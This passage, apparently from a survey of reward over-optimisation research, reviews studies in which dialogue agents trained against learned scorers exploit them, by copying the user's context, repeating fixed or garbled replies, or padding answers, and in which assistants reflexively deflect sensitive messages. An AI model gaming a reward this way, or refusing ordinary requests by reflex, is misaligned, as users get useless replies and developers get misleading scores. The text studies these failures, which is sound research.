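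Cui and colleagues report that this training made the agent more coherent than imitation alone, but they do not claim that it works better than reranking, a method related to best-of-n sampling. Reranking 20 candidates raised the tenth-turn figure from 21.9 to 86.4 per cent without changing the agent's parameters. Evidently the agent could already generate coherent replies, and the main difficulty was selecting them.

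The same classifier supplied the reward, chose among the candidates and measured the result, so some of the improvement may be specific to the classifier. Its coherence rates correlated with human ones at 0.78, but that comparison used conversations from agents that had not trained against it. People did not rate the rewarded agent or the reranked replies. A classifier that detects contradictions would probably accept a bland reply such as "That sounds nice", because it contradicts almost nothing.

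A scorer can also do less damage if it only chooses among existing replies. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes MILABOT, a system built this way for Amazon's Alexa Prize competition. It had 22 response models, including templates, search tools and neural networks, and reinforcement learning trained only the component that picked one of their replies. A bad policy could pick the worst candidate, but it could not generate a new reply to get a higher score.

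Serban and colleagues trained the scorer on about 200,000 crowdsourced ratings of how appropriate a reply was. They noticed that raters were too generous to generic replies, which become tiresome when repeated, so they lowered some of those ratings by hand. In a live test with roughly 200 users per version, a version that chose the highest-scoring reply averaged a user rating of 2.80 out of 5, slightly below the 2.86 for a hand-written rule. A version that used reinforcement learning to maximise the learned score over simulated conversations averaged 3.15.

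Another version shows the risk of judging a policy by its own training objective. Serban and colleagues trained it to maximise an estimate of user ratings based on past conversations. It scored highest on that estimate, at 2.45 against 2.08 for the eventual winner, but real users rated it only 2.86. The team had warned before the live test that the estimate was biased in this version's favour.

### Training until the behaviour settles

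Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022), in *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, used reinforcement learning as a stress test. Researchers were starting to evaluate chatbots with learned scores, and the team wanted to know what a chatbot would do if it were rewarded for nothing else. They started from Blenderbot, then a leading open-domain chatbot, and trained it against six scores:

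- The retrieval score from USR, a set of dialogue metrics, comes from a response-selection model.
- USR's masked-language-model score measures how natural the wording of a reply is.
- USR's combined score is a regression on the other two.
- MAUDE learned by noise-contrastive estimation, which also trains a model to distinguish real examples from false ones.
- The Blenderbot language-model score depends on how probable Blenderbot's own language model finds the reply.
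- ATT is an adversarially trained classifier that tries to distinguish human replies from machine ones.

*Report from the NSF Future Directions Workshop on Automatic Evaluation of Dialog* (Mehri, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes how USR and MAUDE work, and concludes that learned metrics of their generation matched human judgement only moderately and generalised poorly.

The stress test covered three datasets: DailyDialog, Empathetic Dialogues (in which people describe emotional experiences) and PersonaChat (in which they play assigned characters). Each run lasted 15 epochs of 500 updates, because pilot runs had shown that this was long enough for the agent to reach a degenerate strategy. For each pairing of score and dataset, the team did ten runs and kept the one with the highest reward. The paper describes no KL penalty. The team trained the agent on the validation conversations and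 measured rewards on the test conversations.

In three of the 18 selected runs, the agent ended up copying parts of the context, sometimes with a short preface or a changed pronoun. In two, it filled a template with words from the context, such as "I'm not sure if I'd like to …" followed by a borrowed phrase. In the other 13, it converged on what the team call a fixed response.

The table gives the average scores. The plain copy repeats the context as a reply, and the last column gives scores for the strategy the team extracted from the trained agent. The correlations are rank correlations with crowdworkers' ratings. For each dataset, the crowdworkers rated 600 to 800 replies written by people and ordinary chatbots.

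| Score | Dataset | Correlation with human ratings | Untrained Blenderbot | Human replies | Plain copy | Trained agent's strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USR retrieval | DailyDialog | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.928 | 0.998 | Copying, 0.998 |
| USR retrieval | Empathetic | 0.524 | 0.935 | 0.891 | 0.996 | Copying, 0.994 |
| USR retrieval | PersonaChat | 0.605 | 0.847 | 0.927 | 0.925 | Fixed reply, 0.977 |
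| MAUDE | DailyDialog | 0.211 | 0.664 | 0.898 | 0.921 | Fixed reply, 0.985 |
| MAUDE | Empathetic | 0.086 | 0.820 | 0.942 | 0.935 | Fixed reply, 0.976 |
| MAUDE | PersonaChat | 0.357 | 0.844 | 0.951 | 0.898 | Fixed reply, 0.933 |
| USR masked language model | DailyDialog | 0.138 | 0.426 | 0.409 | 0.811 | Fixed reply, 0.505 |
| USR masked language model | Empathetic | 0.452 | 0.298 | 0.384 | 0.885 | Fixed reply, 0.912 |
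| USR masked language model | PersonaChat | 0.303 | 0.185 | 0.267 | 0.794 | Fixed reply, 0.852 |
| USR combined | DailyDialog | 0.559 | 4.951 | 7.904 | 9.429 | Template, 7.091 |
| USR combined | Empathetic | 0.573 | 7.645 | 7.611 | 9.617 | Template, 7.240 |
| USR combined | PersonaChat | 0.585 | 6.797 | 7.512 | 8.933 | Copying, 7.542 |
| Blenderbot language model | DailyDialog | 0.201 | 0.096 | 0.183 | 0.233 | Fixed reply, 0.239 |
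| Blenderbot language model | Empathetic | 0.287 | 0.087 | 0.264 | 0.358 | Fixed reply, 0.333 |
| Blenderbot language model | PersonaChat | 0.266 | 0.070 | 0.153 | 0.223 | Fixed reply, 0.250 |
| ATT | DailyDialog | 0.154 | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.0002 | Fixed reply, 0.435 |
| ATT | Empathetic | 0.385 | 0.001 | 0.120 | 0.054 | Fixed reply, 0.731 |
| ATT | PersonaChat | −0.099 | 0.0006 | 0.0024 | 0.0001 | Fixed reply, 0.813 |

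The retrieval score on DailyDialog is the closest test of response selection. Untrained Blenderbot averaged 0.440, human replies 0.928 and copying 0.998. In one conversation, a patient says they felt fine until an hour ago and then doubled over, and the doctor asks whether they have exercised hard or played sport. Instead of answering, the trained agent repeated both almost word for word and scored 0.9986.

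The fixed replies are mostly grammatical and friendly. The agent trained against MAUDE on DailyDialog learned to say "I hope it works out for you. What kind of car did you get?" This reply scored 0.99 in a conversation about a business meeting. The most extreme result came from ATT on PersonaChat, where the agent settled on a jumble of exclamation marks, numbers, asterisks and swear words. It scored 0.813, while human replies averaged 0.0024.

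The strategies in the last column scored higher than human replies in 15 of the 18 pairings. The agents' average rewards, which could differ from those of the extracted strategies, were higher than the human scores in all but one pairing.

Two details call for caution, although neither makes the copied or repeated replies any better. First, "fixed reply" is sometimes a loose description. The most common reply made up at least 70 per cent of the agent's output in only eight of the 13 cases, and the team classified the other five by hand. With the Blenderbot language-model score on PersonaChat, the most common reply made up just 1 per cent. Second, on DailyDialog and Empathetic Dialogues, the paper lists identical values for human replies and for a retrieval chatbot on five of the six scores, although crowdworkers rated the two differently. The chatbot may often have retrieved the real reply,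 or the human figures may contain a mistake.

The retrieval score's correlations with human ratings were among the highest in the table, and the two weakest chatbots on DailyDialog received low scores from both the retrieval model and the crowdworkers. These results gave little warning of the problem, because a sample of ordinary systems is unlikely to include a chatbot that repeats the conversation back to the user.

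### Wrong target or estimation error

Copying is roughly what one would expect from an agent that perfectly optimised a response-selection score, since few replies identify a context better than a repetition of it. This would mean the scorer was trained on the wrong objective. Estimation error may also have contributed. People rarely repeat a conversation back to each other, so the training data contain few verbatim copies, and a scorer that relies on shared words would also rate such copies highly.

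A fixed reply cannot be explained in the same way. The ideal score depends on the ratio R = p(y | x) / p(y). Because p(y), the reply's overall frequency, is the average of p(y | x) over all contexts, R averages 1 for any one reply. A reply that is more common than its average after some contexts must therefore be less common after others.

If a scorer learns from equal numbers of real and random replies and outputs the probability that a reply is real, its ideal output is R / (1 + R), where R is how many times more common the reply is in the given context than overall. A reply that is equally common in every context always has an R of 1 and an output of 0.5. If a reply follows only one context in a thousand, R is 1,000 there and 0 elsewhere, so the output averages about 0.001. No reply can average more than 0.5, because R averages 1 across contexts and the output rises more slowly as R increases.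 If training used more random replies than real ones, this maximum average would be lower.

On PersonaChat, the agent trained with USR's retrieval score as its reward learned a fixed reply that scored 0.977 on average. The reply begins "I love to be a musician. I love music", and the agent used it even in a conversation about tea and museum tours. The scorer was trained on PersonaChat itself, so unfamiliar conversations do not explain the high score. If the scorer's output is close to a probability, its score for this reply was badly wrong, and the agent learned to exploit the error through reinforcement learning.

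Deriu and colleagues did not test this diagnosis, which is inferred from the mathematics of the ideal score. It also does not apply to every score in the table. A language model may accurately assign a high probability to a bland, common sentence, so when the reward is a language-model score, a bland fixed reply may reflect a wrong target rather than a scoring error. ATT's high scores for strings of swear words are more clearly errors, since people hardly ever write like that.

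The team suggest that the agent gets stuck because it nearly always writes the same reply, so it seldom samples anything else and has little chance of discovering a better one. In the run they plot, the language-model loss fell from about 4 to 0.5, which means the agent had become nearly certain of what to write. Over the same period, the average reward rose from 0.78 to 0.92, and the share of the most common reply rose from zero to 94 per cent. The table also supports this explanation. With the masked-language-model score on DailyDialog, the agent settled on a fixed reply worth 0.505, although copying would have earned 0.811. The trained agents' rewards therefore understate how high an agent could push these scores.

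### Why some agents improved and others collapsed

The studies differ in too many ways for any single cause to account for the contrast, and nobody seems to have varied the likely causes one at a time. Training length is a plausible cause. Deriu and colleagues trained until the agent reached a degenerate strategy, but Zhang and colleagues do not report the number of updates. The "Wade, Wade, Wade" reply could reflect an early stage of the same process, although a single example is weak evidence.

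The KL penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because Cui and colleagues reported a gain with one and Zhang and colleagues reported a gain without one. The quality of the starting agent may matter more. Zhang's imitation agent often gave replies unrelated to the post, so a reward for relatedness could improve it a lot before the scorer's faults mattered. Blenderbot had less room to improve because its replies were already fairly good, with crowdworkers rating them between 1.4 and 1.6 out of 2.

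How a study evaluates its agent also affects what it can find. Zhang and colleagues used human evaluators, who would have noticed if the agent gave the same reply to every post. Cui and colleagues scored the agent with the same classifier that had rewarded it, a test that could miss a collapse into bland replies. Deriu and colleagues read the output and looked for repetition.

The team chose the highest-reward run out of ten, which makes the results look worse than a typical run would. This choice is somewhat realistic, since a developer who keeps the best-scoring checkpoint does the same. It is unlikely to be the main reason for the collapse, because the team report that the agent almost always converged to one of the three strategies.

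### Newer models

These agents are all early systems. Zhang's agent was an LSTM, a type of network that predates the transformers used in current language models, and BART and Blenderbot are small and weak by 2026 standards. No one appears to have published a repeat of Deriu and colleagues' experiment with a current model and a pure response-selection score.

The closest parallel is *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024, to predict what a person would say next in DailyDialog conversations. Another copy of the same model was given the real next reply and rated how closely the agent's reply matched its meaning and how much of its information the agent's reply included. In response selection, the scorer assesses a reply without the real one for comparison. A scorer that has the real reply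 should in principle be harder to exploit, since a reply that suits every context will not match the particular thing that a person said.

The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.8 out of 2 when the agent reasoned before replying and 1.4 when it did not. But when two annotators compared 100 of each agent's replies with the real ones, without knowing which was which, the original model won 36.5 per cent of the comparisons and neither judge-trained agent won any. The judge-trained agents' replies had become long and over-accommodating, with needless affirmations and clarifying questions. Some listed several possible replies in brackets, and some repeated recent turns verbatim, much as Deriu's agents had copied the context.

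Gandhi and colleagues filtered out some of the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, but the agent found other tricks. The KL penalty had a very small weight, 0.001 according to the main text and 0.01 according to the appendix. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, but it was too expensive to use as the judge during training, so they did not test whether an agent could learn to exploit it too.

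The same study tried another remedy for unnatural replies: dropping the judge and training the model directly to give the real replies a higher probability. Plain imitation won 47.25 per cent of comparisons with real replies. A version that also rewarded the model's reasoning for making the real reply more probable won 49.75 per cent, practically a tie. The data therefore contained what the agent needed to learn, but the judge's score conveyed it poorly. However, the aim here was to sound like a person in everyday conversation, and an assistant that has to give better answers than the recorded ones cannot rely on imitation alone.

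Scorers meant to distinguish human from machine replies also still fail in familiar ways. In *Limitation Learning* (2025), a dialogue agent trained against such a scorer received its highest rewards for a single word followed by a question mark. *Echo-N1* (2025) reports that when a language model judged whether replies sounded human, the agent kept producing strange outputs that the model judged to be human-sounding.

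*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a newer form of contrastive training, in which scorers of up to 7 billion parameters learn to recognise whether two outputs come from the same policy. As in response selection, the training labels do not require human judges. The 7-billion-parameter version picked the preferred answer 85.5 per cent of the time on creative writing tasks, compared with 57.9 per cent for the best earlier models tested. This accuracy was measured on a fixed set of answers, and it may not last once an agent trains against the scorer. USR's retrieval score also agreed fairly well with people on ordinary replies before an agent began training against it.

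## Over-optimisation: definition and measurement

Over-optimisation is optimisation past the point where raising the proxy reward stops improving the replies. Finding that point requires measuring both the proxy reward and the true quality of the replies at many stages of training. Deriu and colleagues trained their agents until the replies were plainly useless. Their results show how badly such training can end, but not when it starts to go wrong.

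### Overstated gains, plateaus and declines

Suppose that during training the proxy reward rises from 0 to 2 and then to 3, on a scale where one point should correspond to one point of true quality. If true quality rises from 0 to 1 and then to 1.4, the gain is real but the score overstates it. If true quality reaches 1 and stays there while the proxy rises from 2 to 3, the additional training achieves nothing. If true quality instead falls from 1 to 0.6, the additional training does harm.

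Over-optimisation, as defined above, includes plateaus and declines but not overstated gains. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) use the word in the same way in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, rather than for declines alone.

The evidence for over-optimisation is that true quality stops rising while the score continues to climb. A gap between the two curves is weak evidence on its own. A scorer that doubled every difference in quality would always overstate the gain, but it would still rank all replies correctly, so optimising it would never do harm.

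In recent training runs, true quality has either fallen after its peak or stayed flat. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model on medical questions, with a reward based on a list of written criteria. True quality, as measured in the experiment, peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 per cent over the last 200 of 600 steps, while the proxy reward climbed to 72 per cent. In a run from *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), true quality peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat, which the paper attributes to a KL penalty.

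### A gold model in place of human judges

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an early measurement of over-optimisation based on human judgements. Researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts, varying how hard they optimised against a preference model, and labellers compared the results with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, the labellers' preferences fell further and further below the preference model's predictions, until the two were negatively correlated.

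That experiment traced a single curve. Learning how the curve depends on the scorer's size or training data requires many curves, each with many points. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which describes a system for simulating human feedback, reports a cost of $242 for crowdworkers to evaluate one model on 805 instructions. At that price, twenty points on each of ten curves would cost about $48,000, and detecting small differences between models would require still more labels.

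Gao and colleagues avoided the expense of human labels by using a gold model, the 6-billion-parameter preference model from InstructGPT. Their agent, usually a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, answered a broad range of written instructions. They used the gold model to label the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs and kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. They trained proxy scorers of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimised the agent against each scorer, and graded the agent's replies with the gold model. The main reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. In a separate test, adding the penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

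Gao and colleagues made the scores comparable by shifting each scorer so that the reference policy's average score was zero. They also rescaled the proxies so that their predicted probabilities matched the gold model's preferences as closely as possible.

One riddle from the experiment illustrates what such a set-up can and cannot detect. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water, and a 12-million-parameter scorer chose among the agent's answers:

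| Samples | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado, with a description of its swirling debris | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole, with a description of the damage it causes | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The experiment counts the tornado answer as a failure because the gold model's score differs from the proxy's. It counts the pothole answer as a success because the gold model rates it slightly above the correct one. The gold model's scores are treated as correct, so the experiment can't detect the gold model's own mistakes. Gold-model experiments therefore measure a scorer's estimation error, but not whether the scorer is estimating the right target. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that human labellers can choose replies that only appear to be what they want.

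A second problem is that the gold model and the proxies may make the same mistakes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used a gold model with 32 billion parameters and trained proxies from the same model family on its labels. The paper warns that part of the measured advantage may reflect agreement with the gold model rather than with people. Gao and colleagues also used GPT-3 models for both the proxies and the gold model. If these models shared a bias, an agent could exploit it and the gold reward would not reveal it.

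Replacing human judges with a model can also remove the inconsistency of human judgement. *AlpacaFarm* optimised agents by reinforcement learning, by best-of-n, and by fine-tuning on best-of-n winners. When crowdworkers labelled the training data and judged the results, the agents' win rate rose and then fell. The same happened with 13 simulated annotators and a quarter of the training labels flipped at random. But when GPT-4 with a single fixed prompt did the labelling and judging, the win rate never fell.

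GPT-4 agreed with the crowdworkers about as often as they agreed with one another, so it would have passed a simple accuracy check as a substitute for them. But its labels were much more consistent, with a variance of 0.10 against their 0.35. The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels produce a worse scorer, which an agent can exploit sooner. Anyone who relied on the GPT-4 results would have concluded that best-of-1,024 was much better than reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred reinforcement learning, which had a win rate of 55.1 per cent against a common opponent, compared with 50.7 per cent for best-of-1,024.

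Inconsistent labels are one cause of over-optimisation, but it can also occur without them. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the labels always favoured the reply with the higher gold score, so they contained no noise, yet gold reward still fell.

### The shape of the curve

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explains why the square root is a natural scale. For a small change in the policy, the average score changes in proportion to the change, but the divergence grows with the square of the change. If a policy chooses between two replies with equal probability, moving to 55/45 gives a divergence of 0.005 nats and moving to 60/40 gives 0.020. The second shift is twice as large and raises the average score twice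 as much, but produces four times the divergence.

Two formulas fitted the gold reward:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

R is the gain in gold reward over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the gold score. The coefficient a determines how quickly optimisation increases the gold reward, and b determines how quickly that benefit diminishes. Both are fitted to the data separately for each method.

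For best-of-n, the gain is a·d − b·d², and its slope is a − 2b·d. The slope is zero at d = a/(2b), which is the peak. Putting this value back into the formula gives a maximum gain of a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is where the maximum occurs.) With a = 1 and b = 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5 and the gain there is 1.25. The divergence is 2.5², or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to about 1,400 samples:

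| Samples (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 1.22 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

With these invented coefficients, four samples give more than half the possible gain, and 256 give nearly all of it. Going far beyond the peak takes a lot of computation but reduces the gain only modestly, because the divergence grows slowly with n.

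For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d. It reaches zero at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain peaks at b·e^(a/b − 1). Because of the exponential, the peak is very sensitive to b. With a = 1 and b = 0.40, it comes at about 20 nats with a gain of 1.8. Lowering b to 0.35 moves it to about 41 nats and raises the gain to 2.2. A modest improvement in the scorer can therefore make much longer training worthwhile. If b is estimated with even a modest error, the chosen stopping point can be far from the true peak.

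Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. But they found both formulas by trying different curves rather than deriving them from a theory. The reinforcement-learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot be right for very small changes. They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, which is inconvenient for developers because they can always see the proxy reward but seldom have a gold one.

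### Scorer size, data and policy size

Larger scorers withstood more optimisation. With data fixed at 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly as the scorer grew. In reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same a for every scorer size, and only b fell as size increased. A lower b means a later and higher peak, so a larger scorer allows more training and gives a better result.

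More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, scorers of every size were barely better than guessing. Repeating the same data hardly helped. Scorers trained for one pass over 2,000 comparisons had an average loss of 0.686 on held-out comparisons, where guessing gives 0.693, and four passes lowered it only to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655 and also gave a substantially better gold reward after optimisation.

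Gao and colleagues found only weak evidence that held-out loss alone predicts how much optimisation a scorer can withstand, regardless of the combination of model size and training data that produced that loss.

A 6-billion-parameter agent started from a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation. Gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same, although one might expect a more capable agent to find the scorer's faults sooner. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both agents are far weaker than current ones.

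Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more alike when compared at equal proxy reward instead of equal divergence. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward eventually peaked higher than that of best-of-n.

The reinforcement-learning formula also predicts the effect of replacing the scorer during training. Suppose a developer trains k scorers in succession on fresh labels, and each one guides the agent over a distance of d/k. Each stage gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), so the k stages together gain d(a − b·log d + b·log k), which is b·d·log k more than a single scorer would gain over the full distance d. The calculation assumes that a and b are the same for every new scorer and that the distances add up. The team did not test the prediction.

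All the reported curves come from one set of instructions, and most use the reinforcement-learning algorithm's default settings, although the team saw similar-looking results on a question-answering task. The team also warns that the trends may not hold for agents that can deliberately manipulate a scorer, which theirs could not.

### How much more data buys

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* proposes one, in which the attainable gain grows roughly in proportion to

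√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the divergence budget, the largest KL divergence from the reference policy that the developer allows.

One theoretical model treats the gold reward of each possible reply as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of N draws is typically about σ√(2 log N) above the average. M comparisons cover at most 2M replies and give no information about the rest. The expected gold reward of a policy that learns only from these comparisons therefore cannot exceed that of the best of 2M draws, whose margin above the average grows like √log M.

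The divergence budget K sets a separate limit of σ√(2K), because a policy that has to stay near the reference policy cannot always give the best reply available to it. The lower of the two limits applies. Best-of-n sampling shows why they have the same form. It picks the best of n draws, and its divergence is about log n − 1 when n is large. The full result replaces M with pM, where p is the share of possible replies that suit a given context.

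It follows that the divergence budget should be about log(pM). A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation without any prospect of a further gain. Taking p as 1 and ignoring constant factors, one can see how little ten times more data buys:

| Comparisons (M) | Useful divergence budget, log M (nats) | √log M | Increase in attainable gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
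| 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.63 | – |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 3.03 | 15% |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 3.39 | 12% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 3.72 | 10% |

Doubling the gain would mean multiplying log M by four. Starting from 1,000 comparisons, that would take a trillion.

To test the law, the team used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons of replies to real users' requests. For each proxy, they sampled 8,192 replies to each of 128 new requests, applied best-of-n and recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They also tried weighting each sampled reply exponentially by its proxy score, which imitates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

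For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M. The data are therefore clear evidence of slow, logarithmic growth. The evidence for the square root is weaker, because log M alone explained 99.0 per cent and the difference was not statistically significant. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √log M. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, statistical tests favoured √log M.

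The theory's assumptions also differ from practice. Real replies are not independent, and a preference model is useful because what it learns about one reply carries over to similar ones. In four examples the team examined, gold scores did not follow a bell curve exactly. The proof that a policy can come close to the limit uses specially designed comparisons, so a policy may do less well with ordinary data. The experiment had 300 comparisons per request, so the number of requests grew with M. The scorer with 600 comparisons had seen only two requests, and some of the later improvement may have come from seeing more varied requests rather than more comparisons. The team did not use human labels or train a policy, and they name both as next steps.

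The theory gives an upper limit on the gain but does not explain why quality should fall. Its ideal scorer gives each reply its expected gold reward given all the comparisons, so a policy that raises this score raises expected gold reward by the same amount. Under the theory's assumptions, extra optimisation can therefore do harm only when the trained scorer makes worse use of the comparisons than it could have.

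### A second scorer as a check on assistant dialogues

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic studied over-optimisation in conversations with an assistant. Crowdworkers talked to language models and, at each turn, chose between two replies. Some wanted help, and others tried to provoke harmful answers. The team split the comparisons in half and trained a preference model on each half. They then trained agents against one model and checked the results with the other, which should not reward an agent for exploiting a quirk that only the first model has.

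The preference model used for training and the one used for checking agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the training model gave the agent higher average scores. Larger preference models were more robust. When small agents trained against equally small scorers, a scorer with 52 billion parameters eventually gave their replies low scores. The widening gap in the main comparison indicates that the training model overstated the agent's improvement, but does not by itself establish that the agent got worse.

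This check is easy to run and does not need a gold model. However, both preference models were trained on the same kind of crowdworkers' judgements of the same kind of replies, so they may share faults, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. Bai and colleagues also found that their preference models could be confidently wrong about well-written but subtly misleading replies, and a second scorer trained on similar data could easily make the same mistake.

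The team therefore also asked crowdworkers to compare versions of their later agents from different stages of training. The agents improved significantly, but by much less than the preference model predicted. Over-optimisation was only part of the reason. During training, the agent wrote one reply to a conversation that other models had produced, whereas in the human test it built on its own earlier replies. When the team ran the preference model on the crowdworkers' conversations, a significant part of the discrepancy disappeared. Differences between training and test conversations can thus create a gap between predicted and actual quality, even if the agent has not exploited the scorer.

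Earlier in the project, many agents gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive message, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that these agents were over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. Refusing or deflecting is easy to learn and scores well on harmful requests, while good help is harder to learn. Harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, but helpfulness scores were still well within it. Training on a larger share of requests for help partly solved the problem. A single average score would have hidden it, because one component can pass its peak while the other is still improving.

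### Training without a separate scorer

Some methods train the agent directly on preference comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred reply more probable relative to the rejected one. It has no separate scorer, but the logarithm of the ratio of a reply's current probability to its probability at the start of training acts as an implicit score.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates rose and then fell as the trained models diverged further from the reference model. With looser constraints on divergence, the models performed best after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. Tests on Anthropic's assistant dialogues showed similar trends.

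Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well. Such data can show that quality rises and then falls without determining the exact shape of the curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly advises against fitting one universal law to studies with different tasks, evaluators and measures.

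## Why selecting on an imperfect score goes wrong

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. The usual explanation is that selecting for a high score also selects for errors in the score, which explains why the score overstates the improvement but not why quality falls. Quality falls only if the errors also have some further property, and there are several candidates.

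### The selection argument

Put quality and score on the same scale, and let the error be the score minus the true quality. The error then covers both wrong targets and estimation errors. The argument has four premises:

1. A reply's score is its quality plus an error.
2. Optimisation favours replies with high scores.
3. The error varies among the replies that the policy can reach.
4. At every level of quality, the errors average zero.

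Among replies of equal quality, those the scorer overrates most get the highest scores, so optimisation favours them. Because this happens at every level of quality, the chosen reply's score is, on average, higher than its quality.

The first premise is true by definition, the second describes the training, and the third is true of any real scorer. People often leave out the fourth, but the conclusion can fail without it. For example, a scorer that rated every reply at exactly half its true quality would understate the best replies.

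Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen option is, on average, worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This shortfall grows with the number of options. If the options are equally good, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the average shortfall at about 0.85 standard deviations of the estimates' error for three options and about two for 30.

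### A worked example with normal errors

Now suppose that quality varies as well, and that quality and error each follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that they are independent, so a reply's quality gives no information about its error. The score is their sum, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.

The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the best-scoring of 100 replies has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.55. Quality and error have the same distribution and enter the score in the same way, so each contributes half of that on average, and the reply's expected quality is 1.77.

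Gao and colleagues prove a more general version. If quality and error are independent, normal and centred on zero, then

expected quality of a reply with score s = s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. If the error had a quarter of the variance of quality, quality would account for 80 per cent of the score instead of half.

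| Samples (n) | Expected score of the chosen reply | Its expected quality | Expected quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The scorer is poor, since half the variation in its scores is noise, and it overstates quality by more with every row. But quality also rises with every row, and stays at 71 per cent of what a perfect scorer would achieve. A developer who knew all this would still choose the highest-scoring reply. The example therefore doesn't show that stronger selection lowers quality, though people often take it to. Gao and colleagues likewise argue that independent normal noise would have kept gold reward rising in their own results, so the fall must have another cause.

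If the scorer's errors are independent of the replies' true quality, selecting by score is on average no worse than picking a reply at random. This holds even if the errors and quality aren't normally distributed. A good reply needs a smaller boost from error than a bad one to reach any given score, so it is at least as likely to reach it.

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards the average, with less reliable estimates shrunk more. This corrects the overstatement, and it can change which reply is chosen only if some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose that quality has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that one reply scores 4 with an error variance of 3 while another scores 3 with an error variance of 0.5. The formula gives the first an expected quality of 1 and the second an expected quality of 2, so the lower-scoring reply is the better choice. In practice,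 the error variance is hard to know, especially for a kind of reply that nobody has checked.

### Errors with heavier tails than quality

The tail of a distribution is the part that contains its extreme values. In a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal, extreme values become rare very quickly. Fewer than 1 per cent of the draws from a standard normal distribution that exceed 4 also exceed 5. Adult height behaves roughly like this. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of personal wealth, extreme values are less rare, and a value that exceeds a high threshold may well exceed it by a lot. If the chance of exceeding x is 1/x³, for example, 51 per cent of the draws that exceed 4 also exceed 5. Formally, a distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

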